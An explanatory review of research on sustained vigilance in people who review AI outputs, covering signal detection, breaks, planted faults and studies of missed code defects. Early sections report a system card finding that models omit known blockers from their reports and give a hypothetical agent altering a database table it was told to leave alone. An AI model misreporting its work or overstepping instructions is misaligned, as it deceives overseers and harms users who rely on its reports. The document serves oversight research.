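# Effects of stimulants, sleep and memory aids on sustained vigilance in human review of AI outputs

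## What reviewers of AI outputs do and how their attention is measured

People who review AI outputs read what an AI system has written or done, and stop or correct what is wrong. The material may be code, a transcript, labels that a model has attached to data, or the log of an agent, which is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as a browser or a file system. Most of this material is usually sound, and reviewers look for faults, which are outputs or actions that they should stop or flag.

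Reviewing AI outputs depends on vigilance, the ability to keep detecting rare and unpredictable signals over a long period. Vigilance fails in tired people and, to some degree, in rested ones. People have long tried to maintain it with sleep, caffeine, prescription stimulants, and memory aids such as checklists and notes. Researchers have studied these measures in drivers, pilots, soldiers, medical staff and student volunteers, but hardly at all in people who review AI outputs. Nearly all the figures therefore come from other tasks, and how well they apply to AI review depends on what reviewers are doing and why they miss things.

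### Approving, watching and auditing

A reviewer may approve an agent's actions one at a time. The agent stops before a consequential step, such as deleting a file, and the reviewer allows or refuses it. OpenAI offers this in ChatGPT Work and in its coding agent Codex, where a confirmation policy can require such approval. A reviewer may instead watch a run live, using a scrolling log or a panel that shows the agent's current plan, and step in when something goes wrong. Or the reviewer may audit the finished code, transcript or labels afterwards, along with any record of the run.

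These review tasks make different demands on attention because they differ in who sets the pace. An agent that needs approval pauses until the reviewer responds, though a reviewer with forty requests in the queue may feel pressure to decide each one quickly. A live run continues while the reviewer watches, so someone who looks away for ten seconds may miss the one action worth stopping. An auditor can take breaks and reread, which makes a lapse in attention easier to repair, provided the auditor notices it.

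Auditing AI outputs can require a lot of reading. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh give the example of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages before answering, and their log ran to 7,230 words. A reviewer reading 240 words a minute would need about half an hour to read the log and check an answer that names two cities.

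Faults in AI outputs can be hard to see, as when a model leaves a problem out of its report. In November 2026 OpenAI released two models that its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as suited to complex professional work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception", where a blocker is anything that stops work from going ahead. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card's finding that both models "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Suppose an agent needs five spreadsheets for a quarterly summary but can open only four. It writes the summary from those four and reports that the summary is finished. Nothing in the report looks wrong, so the reviewer has to notice that it doesn't mention the missing spreadsheet.

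Passi and Singh observed a different kind of fault during fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Scientists had asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly's data for the whole group. By chance, that fly moved at close to the group's average speed, so the result fell within the team's tolerance and passed. The team found the fault only when they checked the agent's procedure.

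### What European law requires

Some of this work will soon be legally required in the European Union. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists the high-risk uses, including software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. The list does not cover an engineer's review of a coding agent's changes to an ordinary website.

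The duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that June, as Pala (2026) reported in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.

Article 14 sets no maximum session length and requires no breaks. Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, criticises the Act for not addressing whether overseers will have the attention for the job, or for how long. Article 26 does oblige organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Limits on working time come from general employment law, which in the EU guarantees a break in any working day longer than six hours. That rule is meant to protect workers' health and safety in general, and it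 is a loose limit for someone monitoring a log.

Hallsworth also thinks that one person can be strained in a single day both by having too much to verify at some hours and by having almost nothing to do at others. He describes a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 workers in which a high degree of AI oversight was associated with 12% more mental fatigue. But reported fatigue doesn't measure how many faults reviewers miss, and a tired reviewer can miss a fault in several different ways.

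### Five ways to miss a fault

An auditor might review a 900-line log of an agent's work on a company database. On line 40 the user tells the agent to leave the customer table alone, but on line 700 the agent changes it.

The auditor may have a lapse, a brief failure to respond, and look at line 700 without taking it in. Alertness affects lapses more directly than it affects anything else in review. Sleep loss makes them more common, and caffeine or other stimulants should help here if they help anywhere. A checklist does little for someone who is not taking in the line in front of them, except perhaps to force a second look.

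An auditor may also stop searching too soon. After finding a harmless bug on line 200, they may feel that the job is done, which radiologists call satisfaction of search. They may feel the same after reading 600 clean lines, and people tend to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rarer. A checklist can show what remains unread. Alertness may make a reviewer more willing to continue, but it is a less certain way to prevent early stopping.

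Interruptions can also make reviewers lose their place. If a colleague asks a question when the auditor is at line 650, the auditor might resume at line 750. Psychologists call carrying out the steps of a procedure in order, without skipping or repeating any, even after an interruption, placekeeping. Sleep loss could plausibly impair it and a tick in the margin could restore it, so both sleep and memory aids may help.

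The auditor may also read line 700 with full attention but no longer remember line 40. Memory aids can help most with this problem, because an accurate note of the user's instructions, kept beside the log, removes the need to remember them. Sleep probably helps somewhat, since tired people hold less in mind, but a rested person can also forget one line among hundreds.

Finally, the auditor may see the change, remember the instruction, and decide that the change was harmless because they do not know that the billing system reads from that table. Coffee will not give them that knowledge, and a checklist can do so only if someone who had it wrote it down beforehand, which limits the checklist to faults that somebody has already thought of. In the fruit fly case, for example, a fully awake reader could study every line of the agent's code and still approve it because they did not know that the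 laboratory computes an average per fly first.

All of this assumes that the auditor has the log. An auditor who receives only the agent's closing report cannot catch the change on line 700 if the report leaves it out, however much they have slept. Passi and Singh treat knowledge of the system, observation of its actions and control over it as preconditions for intervening, and a stimulant provides none of these.

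### Hits, false alarms and the reviewer's threshold

All these failures have the same visible result, a fault that the reviewer didn't flag. Researchers can learn more if they also count the flags on sound items. The hit rate is the share of faults that a reviewer flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer flags. Neither rate means much alone, since a reviewer who flags everything has a perfect hit rate. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, partly for radar, uses the two rates to measure separately how well a person can tell faults from sound items and how readily that person flags.

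In signal detection theory, each item gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. The amounts for sound items follow a bell curve, and those for faulty items follow an overlapping curve of the same width but with a higher average. The reviewer flags any item whose evidence exceeds a cut-off. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion (c) is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the peaks, so a reviewer with a higher c needs more evidence to flag an item and flags fewer items.

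d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the mean of the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

For example, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 might check 2,000 outputs, of which 20 are faulty. If c is 0, the formulas give a hit rate of 84% and a false alarm rate of 16%. If c is 0.8, the rates are 58% and 3.6%. The table gives the resulting counts, with two other reviewers for comparison.

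| Reviewer | Faults caught (of 20) | Faults missed | Sound outputs wrongly flagged (of 1,980) |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 2, c = 0 | 17 | 3 | 314 |
| d′ = 2, c = 0.8 | 12 | 8 | 71 |
| d′ = 1.5, c = 0 | 15 | 5 | 449 |
| d′ = 2, c = 0, but one output in ten passes unread | 15 | 5 | 283 |

Raising the criterion from 0 to 0.8 more than doubles the number of missed faults, although the reviewer can still tell faults from sound outputs as well as before. At ten minutes per flag, it also cuts follow-up time from 55 hours (331 flags at c = 0) to 14 hours (83 flags at c = 0.8). So a reviewer with a high criterion is not necessarily making a mistake. With one fault in every hundred outputs and a d′ of 2, under the theory, the best setting is c = 0.8 if a missed fault is about 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and c = 0 if it is 99 times as bad.

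The reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 and the reviewer who leaves a tenth of the outputs unread both miss five faults. The first reviewer's false alarms rise to 449, while the second's fall to 283 because unread items are never flagged. The formulas give the second reviewer a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about 0.2, so lapses show up as a mixture of poorer sensitivity and greater reluctance to flag. This makes it hard to tell whether coffee helped people to see faults or only made them readier to flag, and impossible to tell from a trial that reports only hits.

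Outside the laboratory, nobody knows a reviewer's hit rate, because nobody counts the faults that the reviewer missed. To estimate it, an organisation has to plant a fair number of known faults among the outputs. With only 20 faults and a true hit rate of 84%, a reviewer could easily catch 14 one week and 19 the next by luck. Planted faults may also be useful for giving reviewers feedback. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* (Al-Shargie, Tariq and colleagues, 2019), a review of ways to keep people attentive, reports that people who get feedback on their hits and false alarms tend to sustain their attention better. The feedback was given in games and laboratory vigilance tasks, where the experimenter knew every right answer.

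### Reaction-time tests and trials

The standard test in much of the research on sleep and stimulants is the psychomotor vigilance task (PVT), which is far simpler than reviewing AI outputs. A person watches a screen, usually for ten minutes, and presses a button as fast as possible whenever a signal appears, at irregular intervals of two to ten seconds. Rested adults mostly respond in about a quarter of a second. The experimenter counts a response slower than half a second as a lapse, and usually also records average speed and the number of presses with no signal on the screen.

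The PVT takes almost no skill, and people improve very little with practice, so researchers can repeat it every few hours through a night without sleep and attribute most of the change in scores to sleepiness. It is a poor stand-in for review for the same reason. Its signals come several times a minute and always look the same, while a fault in an agent's log may come once in a thousand lines and look like nothing the reviewer has seen before. A good PVT score is evidence that a person is awake and responding, but it doesn't show whether they would have caught the fruit fly error.

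Trials also report different measures, such as lapses, response times or hits. To compare them, researchers convert each result into a standardized mean difference (SMD), the difference between the means of two conditions divided by the standard deviation. If people on a placebo catch 80% of targets on average, people on caffeine catch 83%, and the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, the SMD is 0.3. A person picked at random from the caffeine group would then outscore a person picked at random from the placebo group about 58% of the time. By a common convention, an SMD of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

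A standardized mean difference (SMD) is more informative than the labels Al-Shargie and colleagues use in their summary, which classify each technique's effect on vigilance as "positive", "negative" or "no difference" without giving its size. But the tests still differ, even when their results are on a common scale. Converting an SMD of 0.3 for speed on the psychomotor vigilance task (PVT) into a number of extra faults caught requires substantial assumptions about how many missed faults are due to lapses in attention.

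The better drug studies are placebo-controlled, meaning that some participants take the drug and others take an inert pill that looks the same, so that expecting to feel sharper affects both groups equally. In a crossover trial, each person takes both pills on different days, in random order, and researchers compare that person's results on the two days. Because people differ widely in how they cope with lost sleep or a dull task, this design can detect an effect with far fewer participants. However, people may improve at the task by the second visit, and the drug may still be active then if the visits are too close together. Participants can also often guess which pill they took, because the effects of a strong stimulant are noticeable. Sleep loss and checklists can't be disguised at all, since participants know whether they have been up all night or are using a checklist.

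## Whether detection falls during a long session

During the Second World War, British airmen who watched radar screens for German submarines missed more of them the longer they had been on watch. In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. He reproduced the job in a laboratory with a task called the clock test. Observers spent two hours watching a clock-like hand move in regular steps and looking for the occasional double step. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that detections dropped steeply in the first half hour and then declined more slowly. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Academies chapter on tank crews, puts the early drop at about 10%.

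The vigilance decrement is a fall in detection, or a slowing of response, as time on a task increases. Many experiments have reproduced it, and at least half of the loss often occurs in the first 15 minutes. If it also occurs in AI review, an auditor will miss more faults an hour into a session than five minutes in, even after a good night's sleep.

In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) recount Mackworth's finding that a telephone call during the watch, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline in detection, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Amphetamine also helped for a short time.

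### Why attention might fade

Psychologists still disagree about why detection falls during a long session. One group thinks that close attention uses up a limited mental resource that only rest can restore. A second group blames underload, meaning that a monotonous task provides too little stimulation, so the mind wanders and people miss targets. A third explanation is that attending to one task means neglecting others. The longer the task goes on without reward, the more attractive the alternatives become, and people shift some of their attention to them. On this view, people could still do the task well but have less reason to.

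These explanations lead to different expectations about remedies. Their proponents have mostly argued about rest and motivation, so the expectations for stimulants in the last column are inferences.

| Explanation | A break | A reward or feedback, without rest | A stimulant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depleted resources | Restores performance | Raises performance overall, but it declines just as fast | Might raise performance overall, but should not replace rest |
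| Underload | Helps if it interrupts the monotony | Helps by renewing interest | Should help, because it raises arousal |
| Rising cost of not doing something else | Helps if people can turn to the other things | Slows or stops the decline | Helps if it makes the task feel more worthwhile |

In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) tested whether feedback reduces the decline in detection over time. They had 595 students watch characters flash on a screen about once a second for nine minutes and press a key whenever they saw a zero. The task paused for ten seconds after every 90 characters. During the pause, half the students saw their accuracy score and the others saw only a countdown. Sensitivity (d′) fell by 0.17 per block without feedback and by 0.03 with it. Both groups had the same rest, so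 it's hard to see how a depleted resource could explain the difference.

In some earlier experiments that Robison and colleagues cite, even false feedback, unrelated to how people had done, improved performance. That suggests feedback works partly by motivating people. But they also list several studies in which feedback made no difference. Spotting zeros for nine minutes is also very different from reviewing an agent's logs for an afternoon.

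Detections may also fall because people's expectations change. People who have just been told to look for something tend to overestimate how often it will appear, and they flag less as they learn how rare it is. The psychologist A. Craig reanalysed 30 published studies in 1978 and found that this adjustment could account for much of the decline in detections, so a person who misses something late in a session isn't necessarily tired.

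### Whether people see less or flag less

A stimulant is more likely to help if people miss targets because their attention lapses than if they have raised their criterion for reporting one. Researchers have argued since the 1960s about which of these happens, and whether sensitivity also falls.

In 1995 Judi See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in most of them, with an average effect size of 0.73. David Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that many of these losses might be artefacts. If someone makes no false alarms in the first ten minutes and then becomes more reluctant to flag, their hits fall but their false alarms can't go below zero. Calculated d′, a measure of sensitivity, therefore falls even though they can still tell targets from non-targets as well as before.

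To test this, Thomson's team had people look for the names of four-legged animals in a stream of words. For some participants, the team added the names of other animals as lures, which led to more false alarms. When the team compared responses to targets with responses to lures alone, it found that people still became more reluctant to flag words over time, but it no longer found a loss of sensitivity.

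Klein and Feltmate describe a 2021 analysis by Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani that separated the three possibilities by varying signal strength. The analysis found lower sensitivity, a higher criterion and more lapses. Another team then applied the same method to a much larger set of data and found evidence of more lapses rather than lower sensitivity. A higher criterion and more lapses are therefore the better supported explanations, and of these, only lapses are an obvious target for caffeine.

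### Which tasks make the decline larger

People miss more targets when items arrive quickly, and their performance usually declines faster, even if the share of targets stays the same. Detection is also harder to sustain when targets are faint or brief, or when they appear at unpredictable times or places. Performance suffers further if the items themselves arrive at irregular intervals, because people can't rest between them.

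In 1979 Raja Parasuraman compared tasks in which people have everything they need for a decision at once with tasks in which they must compare each item with one they remember. In his experiments, sensitivity declined only when people had to rely on memory and the items came quickly. See's later analysis found declines in a wider range of tasks.

Task complexity has no consistent effect on whether detection declines. In one experiment, people watched three displays at once, and their detection began to decline from the first signal. In others, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. Practice can help. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which people practised for several hundred trials until detection became automatic, after which their performance stayed steady.

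For anyone who reads finished text, how long the signal lasts may be the most relevant feature. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when signals stay in view until someone responds. A bad line in a log stays where it is, unlike a double jump of Mackworth's clock hand, which is over in a moment.

### A million mammograms

The strongest evidence against a general decline comes from breast cancer screening in England. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed the mammograms (breast X-rays) of 1,069,566 women. The 360 experts who read them were radiologists and other qualified staff, who each had to read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year. For each decision, the researchers counted how many cases the expert had read since their last gap of at least 20 minutes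 between decisions. They treated a cancer as missed if the woman's symptoms led to a diagnosis within three years of a clear screening result.

Sensitivity, here the share of cancers the experts caught (the hit rate), did not change detectably over 200 cases. But the experts recalled fewer women for further tests as a session went on, with the rate falling from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% at the 200th case. They also read faster, averaging 74 seconds per case at the start and 55 seconds by the end. At the median reading time of 36 seconds, 200 cases take two hours, as long as Mackworth's watch.

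In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between those two recall rates amounts to 28,400 women called back unnecessarily. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore advise screening centres to let experts read several batches in a row if they wish, with few interruptions.

The result rules out a collapse in detection, but not a modest decline. The odds of finding a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five further cases (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 cases, that compounds to a fall of about 8% in the odds, with an interval from a fall of 21% to a rise of 3%.

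Recalls fell during a batch whether experts read the cases forwards or backwards, so the fall cannot be explained by higher-risk women tending to come first. The data came from a randomised trial in which two experts read each woman's mammograms, and in half the batches the second expert read the cases in the opposite order. If the order of the women were responsible, recalls would have risen for the experts who read backwards. Experts reading in either order also sped up as the batch went on.

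The original trial, reported in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016), also tested a possible remedy, which was to have two experts read each batch in opposite orders. If experts tire during a batch, at least one of them should then be fairly fresh for each woman, so the pair should find more cancers. Pairs found cancer in 0.88% of women when reading in opposite orders and 0.87% when reading in the same order, a difference well within chance. Half the batches held 35 cases or fewer, though many experts read several batches in succession.

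Letting readers choose when to stop may also have skewed the results. Someone who felt tired and stopped after 60 cases is missing from the figures for case 150. The researchers repeated the analysis for sessions of different minimum lengths and found the same fall in recalls and reading time, so having slow readers in short sessions and fast readers in long ones does not explain those trends. That check did not cover cancers found, and it can't show what would have happened if tired readers had been made to continue.

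This freedom may be why performance held up. The experts could look at an image for as long as they needed, and the targets did not disappear. The experts could also take breaks when they wanted, and they had a strong reason to care about the result. Mackworth's observers had none of the first three advantages, and the study cannot separate the effects of the four.

### The Norwegian data

Norwegian data seem at first to contradict the English data. *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) analysed nearly three million mammogram readings by 148 radiologists, covering 610,104 women. Estimated sensitivity, adjusted for time of day, weekday and differences between radiologists, fell from 88.6% at the 10th case in a batch to 85.9% at the 150th and 82.4% at the 300th.

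By the 200th case, Norwegian radiologists flagged about 10% fewer cancers than at the 10th, close to the English estimate of 8% and well inside its interval. False positives also fell, from 5.4% of readings at the 10th case to 4.3% at the 150th. Per thousand readings, that is about 11 fewer false positives and 0.3 fewer cancers found.

Calculated from the Norwegian rates, d′ was 2.8 at both the 10th and the 150th case, while the criterion c rose from 0.21 to 0.33. The radiologists could apparently tell cancers from healthy tissue as well as before, but they required more evidence before flagging. Their median reading time also fell from 35 seconds to 23, which accounted for an estimated 17% of the fall in cancers flagged.

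The Norwegian figures also have weaknesses. Backmann and colleagues counted a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist had flagged it, so the figures exclude cancers that both overlooked. Radiologists also sometimes read suspicious cases first because a coworker had tipped them off. The researchers therefore left the first three cases of each batch out of their model, but any such cases that appeared slightly later would make early performance look better than it was.

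### Airport baggage and the effect of breaks

At European airports, security officers who screen X-ray images of bags must take a ten-minute break or move to another task after 20 minutes. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) tested this limit at an international airport. For four months, 22 officers could screen for up to 60 minutes at a time and stop earlier if they felt tired, while 19 others kept to sessions of about 20 minutes. Both groups worked in a quiet room away from the checkpoint and had at most 20 seconds to decide on each bag.

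The groups did equally well, detecting 85.5% and 85.7% of test threats. Within the longer sessions, the hit rate held steady at low and average workloads but fell when officers had to inspect many bags per minute. This counts against the underload theory, since boredom should do the most damage when there is little to look at. In an earlier airport study with sessions of up to 30 minutes, the hit rate also fell, from 94% to 87% by the end, when officers inspected more than 5.4 images a minute, but it did not fall at slower rates.

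Sessions in the longer group averaged only 35 minutes, so the groups' session lengths differed less than "20 minutes against an hour" suggests. In a survey afterwards, officers put the ideal length at about 32 minutes and said that screening became difficult after about 39. Individual officers accounted for 5.5 times as much of the variation in hit rate as session time, workload, time of day and date combined. A manager's choice of screeners may therefore matter more than the limit on session length.

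Breaks have had mixed effects. In a 1958 laboratory experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in detection. But *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020) reports that professional officers performed as well on a simulated baggage task over a continuous hour as with a ten-minute break every 20 minutes. Those who worked without breaks reported more distress, which is a good reason to provide breaks even if they don't raise the hit rate.

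In the English mammography study, experts recalled more women at the start of the session after a break, and the increase was larger after longer breaks. This produced more false alarms with no detectable gain in cancers found. A compulsory break can therefore somewhat reduce accuracy in self-paced expert work, whereas it can restore detection on a task like Mackworth's.

### Rare faults and planted ones

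People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in laboratory visual searches in 2005 and 2007, and later proposed a model with two causes. When people rarely find anything, they give up each search sooner. They also raise their criterion for calling something a target, so they dismiss some of the suspicious items they notice. Their ability to tell a target from a harmless item stays the same.

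An older experiment shows the same pattern in a vigilance task. In 1969 Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report when one disk was slightly larger than the others. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2% to 36%. When targets were more frequent, people made more hits and more false alarms, as they would if they had lowered their criterion.

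Prevalence can also produce what looks like a decline over time. A reader who has just seen 150 healthy mammograms has good reason to expect the next one to be healthy. Backmann and colleagues think this may partly explain the fall in Norway. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues apply Wolfe's model to their own data, in which experts both searched faster and recalled fewer women. Caffeine would not change a reader's expectation that the next mammogram will be healthy. The hypothetical reviewer in the previous section could have been wide awake and still missed 8 faults out of 20 instead of 3 after raising the criterion.

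Because real threats are rare, airports plant fictional ones. Their software inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a randomly chosen bag, and immediately afterwards notifies the officer that the threat was fictional. Officers see threats more often and get feedback on a task where real feedback is scarce, and the airport can measure each officer's hit rate. In the trial by Buser and colleagues, about one image in 45 contained a planted threat.

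At the same rate, a batch of 2,000 AI outputs would contain about 44 planted faults. If a reviewer's true hit rate were 84%, 44 faults would be enough to estimate it to within about 11 percentage points. The benefit may continue after the planting stops, since people who train with frequent signals still do better when signals later become rare.

Planting faults also has drawbacks. A reviewer who expects more faults will probably raise more false alarms, which someone has to follow up. Planted faults must also be removed before anybody uses the output. At the airport, officers guarded against this problem by rescreening every bag with a planted threat. Making the faults realistic is harder. If they are all deleted files and wrong totals, reviewers may get better at finding those while still missing reports that leave something out. The airport hit rates have the same limitation because they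 cover only planted threats, not the real ones passengers tried to carry through.

### Which of these tasks AI review resembles

Nobody appears to have measured how detection changes over hours of AI review, so we can only judge by how closely the work resembles tasks that have been studied. Watching an agent live is closest to Mackworth's clock, because the agent sets the pace and long stretches may contain nothing of interest. For this kind of review, it is reasonable to expect detection to decline within the first half hour and to keep shifts short as a precaution.

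An audit of finished work is more like reading mammograms, because the auditor sets the pace. The evidence from England and Norway suggests that such an auditor would probably speed up and flag less as the session went on, with at most a small drop in hit rate. But an auditor who must clear 300 transcripts by five o'clock doesn't really set the pace, and neither does a reviewer with a long queue of agent actions to approve. Both are in the same position as the baggage officers at busy times, whose hit rate fell.

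The comparison is weaker on expertise. The mammography experts had years of training, read thousands of cases a year and had their performance audited regularly. A software engineer may know code as well as those experts know mammograms, but have little practice reading agent logs and rarely learn what they missed. Many people who label data or check transcripts are closer to novices. In one simulated baggage task, novices performed equally well under three different break schedules, but that result is little evidence of how they would compare with experts.

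The variety of targets also matters. Mammography experts look for one disease in images with the same standard views. Baggage officers look for a wider range of objects, but they can study a list of them. A fault in an AI output may be a wrong calculation, a forbidden action or a missing sentence, and recognising it may depend on an instruction hundreds of lines earlier. Practice is less likely to make detecting such faults automatic. The task also relies on memory, as did the laboratory tasks in which sensitivity fell, though those tasks were also fast.

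Organisations could look for some of these changes in records they may already have. If reviewers spend less time per item and flag a smaller share of items as a session goes on, they are probably doing what the mammography experts did. Organisations would have to plant faults to find out whether reviewers are also missing more.

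## What people miss when they review AI outputs

In 2026 several research teams planted faults in AI outputs and measured the share that people caught, which ranged from about one in seven to four in five depending on the task. People missed faults because they ran checks that could not have exposed them, did not know the code well enough, or gave the AI the benefit of the doubt. Most of the misses do not look like lapses that sleep or caffeine would prevent. In one experiment people caught fewer faults as a session went on, but the decline explains few of the misses.

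### Checks that could not have found the fault

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew some Python to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code for two tasks. For two others, its code failed an automatic check, so the fault was obvious. Its code for the remaining two had silent defects, which the check did not catch. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions. Before submitting their work, they could read the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

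Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In one task, the code had to keep a running total of a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the task's example might not reveal this, and a test with a cancelled charge would not. A participant could find the defect by reading the code closely or by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

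The researchers traced what participants did in all 71 cases. The table shows where the 43 failures occurred. The causes in the last column are inferences.

| Where the review broke down | Failures | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Ran only the required check | 6 | Stopped too soon |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 | Stopped too soon, or did not know what to test |
| Tested a plausible but unrelated risk | 5 | Did not know what to test |
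| Produced a revealing result but did not recognise it | 5 | A lapse, or a misunderstanding |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 | Lack of skill or time |

In 34 of the 43 failures, participants never produced a result that would have exposed the defect. Being more alert would not alone have led them to try an equal refund. Lapses in attention may still have contributed, because participants could have read the faulty code at any time.

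Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone on repairs, but participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they caught the defect, which fits with reading and thinking. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and beginners 17%, although only seven people were advanced and six were beginners. People who often used AI agents did no better than the rest.

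Tiredness is an unlikely explanation for most of these failures, because participants improved during the session. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after the researchers had shown them their earlier results. They became no more likely to do extra checks, but they recognised more of the defects. They improved even though smartwatch readings suggested that their arousal was gradually falling, and no heart or breathing measure differed between caught and missed defects. However, those readings covered whole tasks, which could hide a brief lapse, and six short tasks are much less tiring than an afternoon of review.

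An obvious failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence. This pattern would fit the prevalence effect.

### How much people remembered

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested whether people find errors more easily in code they wrote themselves. The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each solved one small Java task alone and another with an AI chatbot, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then put four errors into each of the participant's two solutions, and five into a ready-made solution to the third task. An error might change a plus to a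 minus or reverse a condition. Participants did not know beforehand that they would have to search the code for errors.

Participants found 88.5% of the errors in their own code, 80% in code they had produced with a chatbot, and 66.9% in unfamiliar code. They were also faster in code they knew, with a modelled time per error of about 33 seconds for their own code, 42 for the chatbot-assisted code and 87 for unfamiliar code.

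Memory accounts for much of this advantage. For each error they found, participants said whether they had found it by remembering the original code. They credited memory for 59.3% of the errors they found in their own code and 34.3% of those they found in the chatbot's. That is roughly half of all the errors planted in their own code and about a quarter of those planted in the chatbot's. They would probably have found some of these errors by reasoning anyway, so the figures overstate how much they depended on memory.

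This kind of memory would seldom help someone reviewing an agent's work. The researchers changed the code after participants had seen it, so anyone who remembered the original could spot the difference. An agent's mistake is usually already in the code when the reviewer first reads it, so a reviewer who remembers the code perfectly will remember the mistake as part of it. The reviewer needs to remember what the user asked for, like the instruction on line 40 of the database log in the earlier example.

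The result for unfamiliar code is therefore probably the best guide to how well a reviewer would check an agent's code that they had not seen before. It may be too optimistic, because participants knew that the code contained errors and had only a small program to search. They also marked sound code as faulty more often in unfamiliar code, where 12.7% of their marks were wrong, compared with 3.4% in the chatbot's code and 2.4% in their own. More misses together with more false alarms suggest that participants were worse at telling faulty code from sound code, rather than more reluctant to flag errors. The order of the tasks made no significant difference to how quickly people found errors.

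Some participants had also made little effort to understand the chatbot's code. Ten said they had checked it only superficially, and one described the method as "tests pass, zap, done".

### Trusting an AI's judgement

People can also have all the evidence they need and still let an error stand. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score. They told some that a person had given the score and others that an AI system had. Monash Business School's account of the experiment, *AI blind spot*, reports more than 1,300 participants, all teachers from Greece.

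The teachers corrected overly generous scores about equally often whether or not they thought an AI had given them, but they corrected harsh scores less often when they thought an AI was responsible. This increased the researchers' measure of unfair grading by 22%. Megalokonomou attributes the pattern to people taking strictness in an AI as a sign of competence. Inattention does not explain it, because a teacher who was skimming would miss generous errors as well as harsh ones. Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI score.

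*Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. Financial incentives had no consistent effect, which is some evidence that participants were not simply saving effort.

Software engineers seem to react to an AI label differently from teachers. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*. They labelled certain passages as AI-generated, although people had written all the code. Each passage carried the label for some reviewers and not for others.

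Reviewers looked longer at a passage when it had the label. On a complex 25-line passage, they spent about 15 seconds (60%) longer. But their eyes moved across the code in jumps of the same length, which the researchers take as a sign that they read no more thoroughly. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not score whether reviewers found them, so we don't know if the extra time helped.

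In interviews afterwards, some reviewers said they looked for different things in code with the label. Those who trusted AI more expected few logical errors and concentrated on whether the code was readable and consistent, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. A reviewer in the first group could miss a wrong calculation because they were not looking for one.

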